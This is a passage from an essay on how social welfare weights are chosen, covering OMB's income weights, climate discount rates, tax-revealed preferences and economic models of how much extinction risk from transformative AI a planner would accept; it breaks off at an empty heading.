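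If tastes satisfied Gorman's condition and everyone bought some of every good, community indifference curves wouldn't cross and Kaldor's test wouldn't reverse itself. The totals would then show whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. But even if they could, it would be misleading to say that "society prefers" the policy, because the losers prefer the opposite.

More detailed data on what each member of a group buys can help. Chambers and Echenique (2021) use such data to work out when one can use Kaldor's test and whether a proposed division of goods could be efficient. An economist can learn more from these data about what Ana and Ben want, but not how much Ana's loss should count against Ben's gain.

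When people have different tastes, income transfers would be needed to make their total consumption reflect a single set of preferences. If a government redistributed income to maximise a social welfare function, an observer could use total consumption to infer the relative value of bread and wine in that function, and the transfers to infer the relative weights on Ana and Ben. Jerison, in *Optimal Income Distribution Rules and Representative Consumers*, looks for observable signs of such a policy. If each person always gets a fixed share of total income, one sign is that people's purchases become more varied when incomes rise. Surveys of household spending in France, Britain and the United States fit this pattern.

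But a distribution can look optimal by accident. Ana's 80 per cent share maximises a function that gives her four times Ben's weight, even if she simply inherited the money and no official thought about it. To find out whether anyone intended those weights, we would have to ask the people who set the taxes and transfers. We would then know what the government was trying to do, but Ben could still object to it.

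## Whose values do the functions governments use express?

Some governments publish the welfare weights they use, so nobody has to infer them from taxes and transfers. The American economist Charles Manski argues in *What is the General Welfare?* (2025) that the people who choose such weights are usually economists. The US Constitution commits the country to promoting the general welfare, but neither the Constitution nor Congress nor the Supreme Court has defined the term. Economists who study policy need a specific welfare function, so they hypothesise one instead of drawing it from society. Manski accepts that they may have good reasons for their choice, such as evidence about what people want or the need to keep the mathematics manageable. He also thinks some choose a function because it supports the policy they already favour.

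Since James Mirrlees's work in 1971, economists have calculated the best income tax schedule by assuming a utility function for consumption and leisure, transforming it so that gains to people with less count for more, and adding up the results. The strength of the transformation affects how much the recommended tax redistributes. According to Manski, researchers have chosen this strength themselves, without studying how much equality the public wants.

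He gives a partial exception from health care. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years, on a scale where a year in perfect health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. The values in between come from surveys in which people choose between hypothetical states of health, and the institute uses the average of their answers. The public therefore supplies these values, but it didn't decide that officials should average them or add up life years regardless of who gets them.

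### A dollar for Ana and a dollar for Ben

In cost–benefit analysis, governments usually add up what people would be willing to pay for a policy, which favours people who can afford to pay more. Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice research by the economists Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who noticed that following this method can mean moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one. They defended the method anyway, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers, as in Kaldor and Hicks's test.

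In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, allowed agencies to correct for differences in income. It revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to include an optional weight for each income group:

w = (y / m)^(−ε),

where y is the group's median income, m is the national median and ε is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income. The elasticity says by what percentage the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's income rises by one per cent. OMB set it at 1.4. The British Treasury's manual, the Green Book, used 1.3 in its 2022 edition. The table applies both numbers to American households, with the median at $75,000, and adds an elasticity of 1 for comparison.

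| Household income | Elasticity 1.4 (OMB) | Elasticity 1.3 (Green Book) | Elasticity 1 | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | 4.17 | 3.00 | 1 |
| $37,500 | 2.64 | 2.46 | 2.00 | 1 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| $150,000 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1 |

Suppose Ana's household has $150,000 a year and Ben's has $37,500. A regulation would bring Ana benefits worth $100 and cost Ben $30. Without weights, it has a net benefit of $70. With OMB's weights, Ana's gain counts as $38 and Ben's loss as $79, so it has a net cost of $41. The regulation would have a net cost with any elasticity above 0.87, so the decision depends on whether weights are used at all, but not on whether the elasticity is 1.3 or 1.6.

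An unweighted analysis uses an elasticity of zero. OMB (2023), explaining its new circular, quotes peer reviewer Robert Farrow on whether any evidence supports that number: "Not to my knowledge." He still thought zero was a useful reference point because it is easy to understand. But choosing zero also means choosing how much different people count. If the value of a dollar falls with income as OMB estimated, adding up unweighted dollars gives a unit of utility for a household on $400,000 about ten times the weight of a unit for the median household.

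### Where the 1.4 came from

OMB started from *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, in which Acland and Greenberg collected 1,711 published estimates from 158 American and British studies. Some of the studies measure how much people will pay to avoid financial risk, since a person for whom extra dollars quickly lose value will dislike gambling with them. Others look at how people spread their spending over time, how their working hours respond to wages, or how their reported happiness varies with income.

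OMB removed duplicates and added three estimates of how people's willingness to pay for safety changes with income. It dropped evidence that it thought might reflect value judgements, namely a survey of experts and estimates derived from tax rates on the assumption that governments want everyone to make an equal sacrifice. The remaining 1,636 estimates gave 1.37, which OMB rounded to 1.4. Without the evidence on safety, the figure would have been 1.50. Acland and Greenberg preferred 1.6, and they got 1.8 from studies of individual households. The weight for a household on $25,000 would be 4.5 with a figure of 1.37 and 7.2 with a figure of 1.8.

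The Green Book's 1.3 has a narrower basis, a 2008 estimate by Richard Layard and two colleagues. They used surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate how reported happiness varies with income, and got an elasticity of 1.26. They had to assume that the step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale means as much as the step from 8 to 9, and that different people use the scale in roughly the same way.

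OMB insisted that measuring welfare in this way is descriptive and that agencies make a value judgement only when they use the result to make a decision. Acland and Greenberg make a similar distinction in *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs*, recommending weights to correct for the falling value of a dollar as income rises, but not to express a concern about how welfare is distributed. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) likewise presents the weights as a way to count everyone's welfare equally.

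If the estimates show that people on average pay a lot to avoid losing a tenth of their income, then that income matters to them. But most of this evidence concerns how one person values money, and Robbins said nobody could test the step from there to comparing different people. OMB took that step by assuming that individuals are similar unless there is evidence that they aren't. Acland argued in a public comment that only the averages of large groups need to be alike. That is easier to believe, but more studies of this kind wouldn't test that assumption either.

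OMB also had to decide to add up people's utilities. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would want weights that fall faster than marginal utility as income rises. Leaving the distribution of welfare out of the weights, as Acland and Greenberg recommend, amounts to choosing the utilitarian sum, which counts everyone's utility equally. Harsanyi's theorem alone doesn't require that equality. Agencies also can't easily treat the result as mere information, because they are under a standing presidential order to choose regulations that maximise net benefits.

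### Objections to the official weights

Kip Viscusi, an economist who reviewed the draft for OMB, argues in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* (2024) that these weights are not the public's and may instead express the values of the Biden administration's OMB. He wants policy to follow the function that best describes society's preferences, and he sees little sign that society would value a dollar to a household with an income of $400,000 at less than ten cents. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households below that income.

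Viscusi also argues that the weights would waste money. Suppose a household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000. With a weight of 4.66, the house counts as $116,400, so a government could justify spending nearly that much to protect it from a flood. Paying the owner $70,700 in cash instead would leave the owner and the people bearing the cost each $45,700 better off. This is a good reason not to use flood defences to redistribute income when a government can pay cash, but a weaker one if the government is not going to make the payment.

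American agencies value each prevented death at about $12 million, whether the people protected are rich or poor, even though the rich would pay more for their own safety. OMB described this as a kind of income weighting that the government had practised for years. Viscusi supports this strong form of equal treatment for risks to life because "all lives matter, and they matter equally", but he sees no similar agreement that a poor person's house should count for more than its price.

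That may well be true of public opinion, but his evidence is mostly about officials and experts. He cites Biden's promise, agency practice, and a letter in which all past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights. The letter shows what leading specialists in cost–benefit analysis thought, but they are no more representative of society than OMB's staff. No one polled the public about the unweighted method either. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* complained that with the weights "the value judgment is buried in the numbers", but this is equally true of giving everyone a weight of 1, where the judgment is probably harder to notice because no formula appears on the page.

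OMB consulted the public, received 4,498 submissions and answered the main arguments. Supporters of income weights included William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate known for his work on climate change. But in this kind of consultation, officials still decide which arguments to accept.

For less than fifteen months, an agency could give a dollar to someone on half the median income a weight of 2.6. On 31 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) required OMB's director to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reports that the revisions are gone. Viscusi had predicted that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop the weights. The order is about cutting the cost of regulation and contains no argument about how much a poorer person's dollar should count. Voters had elected a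 new president, so the change had some democratic authority. But few of them can have been voting on the weights, and there is no reason to think that Americans' views about rich and poor had changed as much as the weights did.

### People who haven't been born

The same elasticity also affects how much governments care about the future. Most benefits of preventing climate change will go to people who aren't alive yet, so an economist has to decide how much a dollar for them is worth today. The usual starting point is a formula named after the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

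r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate, the percentage by which the value of a dollar falls for each year we have to wait for it. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the percentage by which a unit of utility counts for less because it comes a year later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η is the elasticity that OMB called ε. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1, next year's people will be 2 per cent richer, so an extra dollar will be worth about 2 per cent less to them. The second term therefore reduces the weight on a dollar for richer later generations, as the income weights do for a rich household today.

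Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used δ = 0.1 per cent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 per cent. Nordhaus used δ = 1.5 per cent, η = 2 and g = 2 per cent. The table replaces Stern's assumptions with Nordhaus's one at a time.

| Assumptions | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| With Nordhaus's time preference | 2.8% | $63,000 |
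| With his elasticity too | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| With his growth rate too (all Nordhaus's) | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The last figure is about a fiftieth of the first. Only the growth rate is purely a forecast, and changing it accounts for a factor of less than four. Stern, using a low discount rate, recommended large and rapid cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended starting with moderate cuts.

Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and otherwise counted every generation's utility equally. Ramsey had also treated generations equally in 1928, calling it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less. Nordhaus objected in 2007 that Stern's review "takes the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". He thought climate policy should start from the returns people get on their investments. He chose δ and η so that his model roughly reproduced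 those returns, without claiming that either number was morally right.

Nordhaus also considered a hypothetical quirk of the climate that would reduce everyone's consumption by 0.1 per cent forever, starting in 2200. Under Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up as much as 56 per cent of a year's consumption to prevent it, although later generations will be much richer. With δ at 1.5 per cent and η still at 1, they should be willing to give up only about 0.4 per cent. The economist Partha Dasgupta similarly calculated in 2007 that in a simple economy where investment earns 4 per cent, people would save 97.5 per cent of their income under Stern's values for δ and η. Dasgupta accepted the low δ and took this result as a reason for a higher η. So even economists who agree about treating generations equally may disagree about how much the poorest generation should give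 up.

Another argument for market rates is practical. If investments return 5.5 per cent, $4,700 invested now will grow to $1 million in a century. Spending $249,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage would then be a poor way to help the people who would suffer it. But those people would gain from the investment only if someone made it, kept reinvesting the returns for 100 years and handed over the money. Three economists who commented on OMB's draft wrote that the idea of such compensation "strains credulity".

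Stern and his defenders replied that using market rates also requires an ethical judgement. Broome argued that when people borrow and lend, they often think only of their own interests, so the rates they accept don't show what they believe they owe to strangers in the next century. Those strangers can't take part in today's markets, and the rich have more influence on interest rates than the poor do. Nordhaus could fairly say that he had used evidence where Stern used his own judgement, but it was an ethical judgement to use that evidence to decide what we owe to later generations. As Manski notes, economists could ask people alive today what discount rate they want, but in practice the researchers who build climate models choose it.

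*Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp and three colleagues, reports a survey of about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The median recommendation for long-term projects was 2 per cent and the mean about 2.3, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. A payment of $1 million in 100 years is worth $1 million today at 0 per cent and $73 at 10 per cent. The median for δ was 0.5 per cent, although the most common answer was zero. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2 per cent acceptable, a surprising amount of agreement after the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Many didn't use the Ramsey formula to reach their recommendation, and most thought that governments should consider both ethical principles and market evidence. OMB dropped this survey when it estimated its elasticity, because the answers might include the experts' own values.

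Official guidance doesn't always follow one set of values. The Green Book uses an η of 1 in its discount rate, which is 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5 per cent, but 1.3 in its income weights. Using 1.3 for both would raise the rate to 4.1 per cent. In the United States, Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB raised the default rate from 1.7 per cent in its draft to 2.0 per cent in the final version. The reinstated 2003 circular uses 3 and 7 per cent. At a constant 2 per cent, $1 million in 100 years is worth $138,000 today, compared with $52,000 at 3 per cent and $1,150 at 7 per cent. Both circulars, however, allow lower rates for effects on later generations.

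### Working backwards from taxes

An economist can look for the weights in what governments already do instead of choosing them. François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro reversed Mirrlees's calculation in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (2012). They started with the French distribution of incomes, the actual tax rates and an assumption about how people's work responds to taxes, then looked for the social welfare function that would make the existing tax system the best one available.

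The calculation is simplest for the top tax rate. Suppose a government raises the rate just enough to collect one more dollar from high earners, before they react. They respond by earning less, which costs the government some revenue. For a tax rate t, the loss is a × e × t/(1 − t), where e measures how strongly their earnings respond and a describes the distribution of high incomes. The government should stop raising the rate when the revenue it still gains is worth no more than the dollar was worth to the people who paid it. Writing g now for the welfare weight on high earners, this gives

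g = 1 − a × e × t/(1 − t).

Suppose the tax rate is 60 per cent and a = 2. If an economist estimates e at 0.25, the government's estimated loss is 75 cents of each extra dollar, so g is 0.25, and a dollar to high earners counts a quarter as much as a dollar of revenue. If the economist changes only the estimate of e, to 0.5, the estimated loss rises to $1.50, which implies that cutting the rate would both raise revenue and help high earners. The formula then gives high earners a weight of −0.5, as if the government wanted to hurt them.

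Bourguignon and Spadaro ran into this problem with the French data. When they assumed that work responds weakly to taxes, the weights were positive and declined as income rose. When they assumed a stronger response, the weights on the highest incomes became negative, which would violate the Pareto principle.

Nathaniel Hendren applied a related method to American tax records in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020). He concluded that a dollar to the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. Under OMB's formula, a dollar to a household on $25,000 counts nearly 50 times as much as a dollar to one on $400,000.

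Hendren's weights measure the cost of moving money through the tax system, so they don't need to express anybody's values. If giving the poor $1 through taxes costs the rich $2, a regulation that gives the poor $1 but costs the rich $3 is worse than a tax change that could deliver the same benefit. This argument generalizes Viscusi's point about the house. It also makes Kaldor's test more realistic by counting the losses that occur when people change their behaviour in response to taxes. But if the government rejects the regulation and doesn't change taxes, the poor lose the benefit and get nothing in return. An evaluator would still have to decide whether $1 for the poor is worth $3 from the rich.

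Election programmes come closer to showing what politicians want. Before Dutch elections, many parties ask the government's economic forecasting bureau to calculate the effects of their plans, so they must specify their tax and benefit proposals in detail. *Revealed Social Preferences of Dutch Political Parties* (2017), by Bas Jacobs, Egbert Jongen and Floris Zoutman, uses the plans of four parties in the 2002 election, from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD. The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor than the right-wing parties did, but all four gave people on middle incomes more weight than the poor and gave the rich a weight close to zero. The parties differed relatively little from one another, and all stayed close to the weights implied by the existing tax system.

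### Asking citizens

Researchers can also ask people directly who they think should get money. For *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed about 1,100 Americans online. They described pairs of people and asked which person in each pair was more deserving of a $1,000 tax break.

In one pair, both people earned $30,000 and paid the same tax, but one worked 60 hours a week at $10 an hour and the other 20 hours at $30. About 43 per cent considered the person with the longer hours more deserving, 3 per cent chose the other and the rest considered them equally deserving. In another pair, the two had the same income but one enjoyed spending money more than the other. About three-quarters thought this made no difference. When respondents ranked people who might receive benefits, they put disabled people and unemployed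 people who were looking for work well above those who could work but weren't looking.

OMB's formula gives the two people on $30,000 the same weight, because it depends only on income. Many of the respondents also cared about how people had earned their money. A utilitarian would give more money to the person who benefits more from spending it, but most respondents wouldn't. If these answers are typical, no weight based only on income can express what Americans think, whatever the elasticity. Saez and Stantcheva therefore proposed letting weights depend on whatever people consider fair, so that they "directly capture society's concerns for fairness".

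Manski finds "society's concerns for fairness" as hard to interpret as the Constitution's phrase "general welfare." The survey is also limited because its respondents were volunteers on a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they weren't giving up any money of their own. Their answers are good evidence that hours and effort matter to many people, but weaker evidence of exactly how much extra weight a 60-hour week deserves.

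### Values, power or mistakes

The Dutch results are hard to explain by any standard ethical theory, since neither utilitarians nor Rawls's followers would normally give middle incomes priority over the poor. Jacobs and his colleagues think electoral politics is part of the explanation. Many voters have middle incomes, and every large party needs some of their votes. On that reading, the weights measure how useful each group is to a party that wants to win.

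But the survey suggests another explanation. Many poor people don't work, while most people with middle incomes do. If Dutch voters share the Americans' view that people who work deserve more help, a party might sincerely give middle earners more weight. The tax plans would look the same in both cases, so we would need other evidence to distinguish the explanations, such as whether parties change their plans when different voters become decisive, or what their officials say in private about whom they want to help.

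Mistakes can also look like values. In the top tax rate example, suppose a minister gives high earners a weight of 0.25 and believes that e is 0.25, so she sets the rate at 60 per cent. If e is actually 0.5, an economist who knows this will infer a weight of −0.5 and might conclude that she dislikes the rich, when she has only misjudged how they will react. The economist may also be the one who is wrong about e. Inferring her values requires knowing what she believed about e when she set the tax, not only how people actually respond.

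Inferred weights may also be ones that nobody chose. The Dutch parties made only small changes to a tax system that earlier governments had built through decades of compromise. A coalition may raise a benefit to please one party and cut a tax to please another without anyone intending the overall result. An economist can still find a function that the result maximises, as with Ana's inherited share of income.

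### Averaging people who disagree

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents state their values, so researchers don't have to infer them. But respondents disagree, and someone has to combine their answers. Suppose Ana says a dollar to a poor family should count the same as a dollar to a rich one, Ben says it should count twice as much, and Cy says six times as much. A proposed regulation would give a poor family $1 and cost a rich one $2.50.

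The regulation passes if we use the average of their answers, which is 3, but fails if we use the median, which is 2. It also fails if we average their answers to the reverse question, how much a dollar to a rich family should count compared with a dollar to a poor one. The consistent answers are then 1, 1/2 and 1/6, which average 0.56, so a poor family's dollar counts only 1.8 times as much as a rich family's. The result changes even though none of the three people has changed their mind. OMB had the same problem with its own evidence, and stopped relying on one estimate after Acland pointed out that the inverse of an average isn't generally the average of the inverses.

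The choice can matter even more over long periods. Someone who wanted to give Stern and Nordhaus equal influence could average their discount rates. This gives 3.45 per cent, so $1 million in 100 years is worth about $34,000 today. Averaging the present values implied by their two rates instead gives $127,000, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1 per cent.

A majority vote could be a reasonable way to choose the weight. If each person prefers weights closer to their own, their preferences are single-peaked, so Ben's 2, the median, would win, and turning the question round wouldn't change the result. But Cy could object that a vote ignores how much is at stake for the poor family, which may not have a vote if it lives abroad. The case for the median depends on accepting majority rule, which respondents might also disagree about.

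Manski suggests that economists could ask people how they would like their preferences combined, but he recognizes that a planner would then need a second-order welfare function to combine their different answers. Discounting adds a further difficulty because most of the people it affects haven't been born and can't be asked.

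## Who sets the acceptable risk in economic models of AI?

OMB used an elasticity to compare rich and poor, and Stern and Nordhaus used it to compare generations. The elasticity also helps determine how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Since 2023, several economists have studied this tradeoff for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change economic and social life at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

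In these models, a planner, an imaginary evaluator with the power to carry out the decision, compares two futures. Without the AI, the economy grows at its usual pace. With it, the economy grows much faster, but there is some chance of a catastrophe, which in most of the models kills everyone. The planner calculates expected social welfare in both futures and picks the one where it is higher. The planner's threshold is the largest risk at which going ahead is still the better choice.

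### One gamble, several answers

Here is an illustration, which is not a forecast. Suppose that AI will either raise everyone's consumption tenfold, permanently and at once, or kill everyone with probability p. If being dead has a utility of zero and today's consumption counts as 1, the planner should go ahead when (1 − p) × u(10) is greater than u(1). The threshold is therefore

p* = 1 − u(1)/u(10).

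To use this formula, the planner has to decide how good life is now. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones starts from American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

The planner also has to decide how fast extra consumption loses value. Economists usually assume that marginal utility is c^(−γ), where γ is the elasticity from the last section. In this context they call it the curvature of utility, or risk aversion. Marginal utility is 1 at today's consumption whatever γ is, so a life worth six years' consumption has a utility of 6. That gives the following thresholds:

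| Curvature | Utility of consumption c | u(10) | Threshold for a tenfold rise | Threshold for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 8.30 | 27.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.90 | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

With a curvature of 2, utility cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a planner who uses it would accept any risk short of certain death if the reward were large enough.

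The Green Book's elasticity of 1.3 gives a threshold of 21.7 per cent for the tenfold rise, and OMB's 1.4 gives about 20 per cent. An official who raised the elasticity to help poor households would also make the planner more cautious, even without having thought about AI. One number need not be used for all these purposes. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that people's wish to keep their consumption steady over time may have little to do with how cautious they are about extinction.

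### Running the risk for longer, and living longer

In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how long to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 per cent risk of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops using the AI when it is worth ten years' consumption.

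With logarithmic utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year is 12 per cent of consumption, so a planner with either curvature would never start. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up".

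His second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption and assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. It also allows for AI halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the planner's thresholds.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
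|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite consumption is 7.1 per cent, half the one-in-seven risk in the illustration. It is lower because a planner who rejects the AI in Jones's model still gets ordinary growth, so extinction would destroy a future richer than the present.

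Longer lives make a big difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. For a planner with a curvature of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Two planners with identical values could therefore disagree strongly because of a medical question, such as whether AI will cure cancer. But the calculation also assumes that an extra century for someone already alive is worth at least as much as a century for someone new, which is a value judgement.

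### Counting future people

In the tenfold example, a planner who cares about future generations accepts the same risk of extinction as one who does not, as long as every later generation would also be ten times richer with AI than without it. Each generation adds to the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion.

The acceptable risk changes if later generations would have become rich anyway. Suppose AI raises the consumption of people alive today tenfold, and people born later would reach that level with or without it. With a curvature of 2, a planner who counts only the living accepts a risk of up to 13.0 per cent. If the planner also counts one future person for each living one, total utility per living person is 6 + 6.9 without AI and 6.9 + 6.9 with it, so the threshold falls to 6.5 per cent. With 99 future people for each living person, it is 0.13 per cent. Whether to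 count future people is contested, because philosophers still disagree about whether failing to be born is a loss to anyone.

Jones gets the same effect by lowering the discount rate, which puts more weight on the future. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, this reduces the threshold from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, and the threshold goes to zero as discounting disappears. But when AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the threshold from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. Every later generation would then benefit from longer lives, and since Jones holds the birth rate fixed, the population would also keep growing. So a planner who cares strongly about the future might refuse almost any risk or accept a nine in ten chance of extinction, depending on how AI affects the death rate.

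*The Economics of p(doom)* contains a more general social welfare function, with one parameter for inequality aversion and another for how much population size counts. Depending on these parameters, the planner may maximise a total that grows with the number of people, disregard the number of people, or consider only the worst-off person. Growiec and Prettner leave inequality aversion out of their calculations, which use a single figure for humanity's consumption, but they account for population size by subtracting some or all of the population growth rate from the discount rate.

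Suppose the discount rate is 3 per cent and the population grows by 2 per cent a year. A planner who ignores population size discounts at 3 per cent, while one who counts it fully discounts at 1 per cent. If AI raises economic growth to 30 per cent a year, counting population fully raises the highest acceptable probability of immediate extinction from 45 to 69 per cent with logarithmic utility, but lowers it from 0.00115 to 0.0007 per cent with a curvature of 2. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so giving the future more weight mostly adds to the potential gains from AI. With a curvature of 2, utility is limited and later generations would be nearly as well off without AI, so the extra weight mostly adds to the loss from extinction.

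### Why some thresholds are so small

Those last two figures are thousands of times smaller than Jones's for the same curvature. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature of 1.5, with a discount rate of 3 per cent and AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. Their planner would accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28 per cent. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 per cent, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28.) The planner would still develop the AI if extinction were certain but at least 196 years away.

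Growiec and Prettner attribute the low thresholds mainly to risk aversion, but another assumption matters more. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a curvature of 2, people already have more than 99.99 per cent of the highest possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. The assumption also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption. The last column of the table replaces that figure with Jones's six years and keeps the rest of their calculation the same.

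| Curvature | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Published threshold | Threshold if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

The figure of six comes from evidence about what people will give up to avoid small risks of death. Similar evidence for 47,000 is hard to imagine, since nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth more than several hundred lifetimes of consumption. But six is also open to dispute, because it measures what people will pay for their own safety and the planner is using it to make a decision about the end of humanity.

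Jones points out that his planner regards a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Many people would disagree, since humanity survives in the second case. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give one reason to treat the two differently: having children can partly or fully make up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk that everyone dies.

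They also find that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. An economist who inferred the discount rate from people's behaviour might therefore recommend less prevention as the danger increased.

### Waiting to learn

A planner may also be able to wait and see whether the technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses (a "disaster" in the model), and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The planner is risk-neutral, so an extra dollar of output is always worth the same and the utility function has no curvature.

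The planner starts out believing there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that estimate, which reaches 3.3 per cent after 40 years. A sector should switch once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology, so the sectors that could do the least damage switch first. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, all sectors have switched after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year.

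The most surprising result is that a better technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the technology's capabilities grow by 3.8 per cent a year, complete adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, the damage grows along with those capabilities. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, $1 of annual damage has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The benefits also become larger, but most of them lie far in the future, so the loss from a few years' delay is small compared with the damage it might prevent.

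The result depends on the discount rate. If the rate were 5 per cent instead of 4, with the other numbers unchanged, complete adoption would take about 36 years with the slower-growing technology and 32 with the faster one. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Lensman's theorem, in which faster growth reduces adoption only after some critical time. They also prove that when the possible damage in a sector is smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

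The case for waiting also depends on being able to learn without using the technology. In the model, the planner learns equally fast whether every sector has adopted it or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, but they note that people could learn safer practices from early use, or that early use could make a disaster more likely. If people discover the dangers mainly through use, the planner would learn very little under a complete ban.

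Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the risk, though his model leaves this out. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that summarises and extends his paper for non-economists, considers how long a pause should be. According to an August 2025 update, a coding error had affected the original answers, and with the error corrected, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

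### Whose curvature is it?

Suppose the tenfold gain comes with a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If Ana has a curvature of 1, Ben 2 and Cy 3, Ana and Ben would accept the gamble and Cy wouldn't. A planner with a curvature of 2 would go ahead. Cy could understand every step of the calculation and still object that his survival depends on someone else's attitude to risk.

People with the same curvature can also disagree. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption than rich people and would take greater risks for it. Suppose that all three have a curvature of 2, but Ana consumes half the national average, Ben the average and Cy twice the average. The thresholds for a tenfold rise are then 26.5 per cent for Ana, 13.0 for Ben and 6.5 for Cy.

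A planner who adds up their utilities would accept a risk of up to 15.3 per cent. At 14 per cent, Ana stands to gain so much that this planner would go ahead even though Ben and Cy both think the gamble is bad. A planner who considers only the lowest expected utility would look at Ana's alone and accept up to 26.5 per cent.

If Ana's consumption stayed the same and only Ben and Cy became ten times richer, the planner who adds up utilities would have a threshold of 7.2 per cent. The planner who considers only the lowest utility would accept no risk, because Ana would risk death and gain nothing. Concern for the worst-off can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on who gets the gains. A model with one consumption figure for everyone cannot show this effect.

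Age has a similar effect. Suppose all years count equally, and AI added 20 years to everyone's life and changed nothing else. A person who expected to live 60 more years would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent, and a person who expected to live 10 more would accept up to 67 per cent. But if the benefits took 20 years to arrive, the older person would probably not live to enjoy them and would have no selfish reason to take any risk.

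Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will make the choice, and judge from these people's public behaviour that they are exceptionally willing to take risks. They suggest that their results for a curvature of 1 or less partly reflect this situation. On that reading, the curvature measures the attitudes of those in power, and the calculation helps to predict what they will do but gives Cy no reason to accept their decision.

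### The modellers' defence

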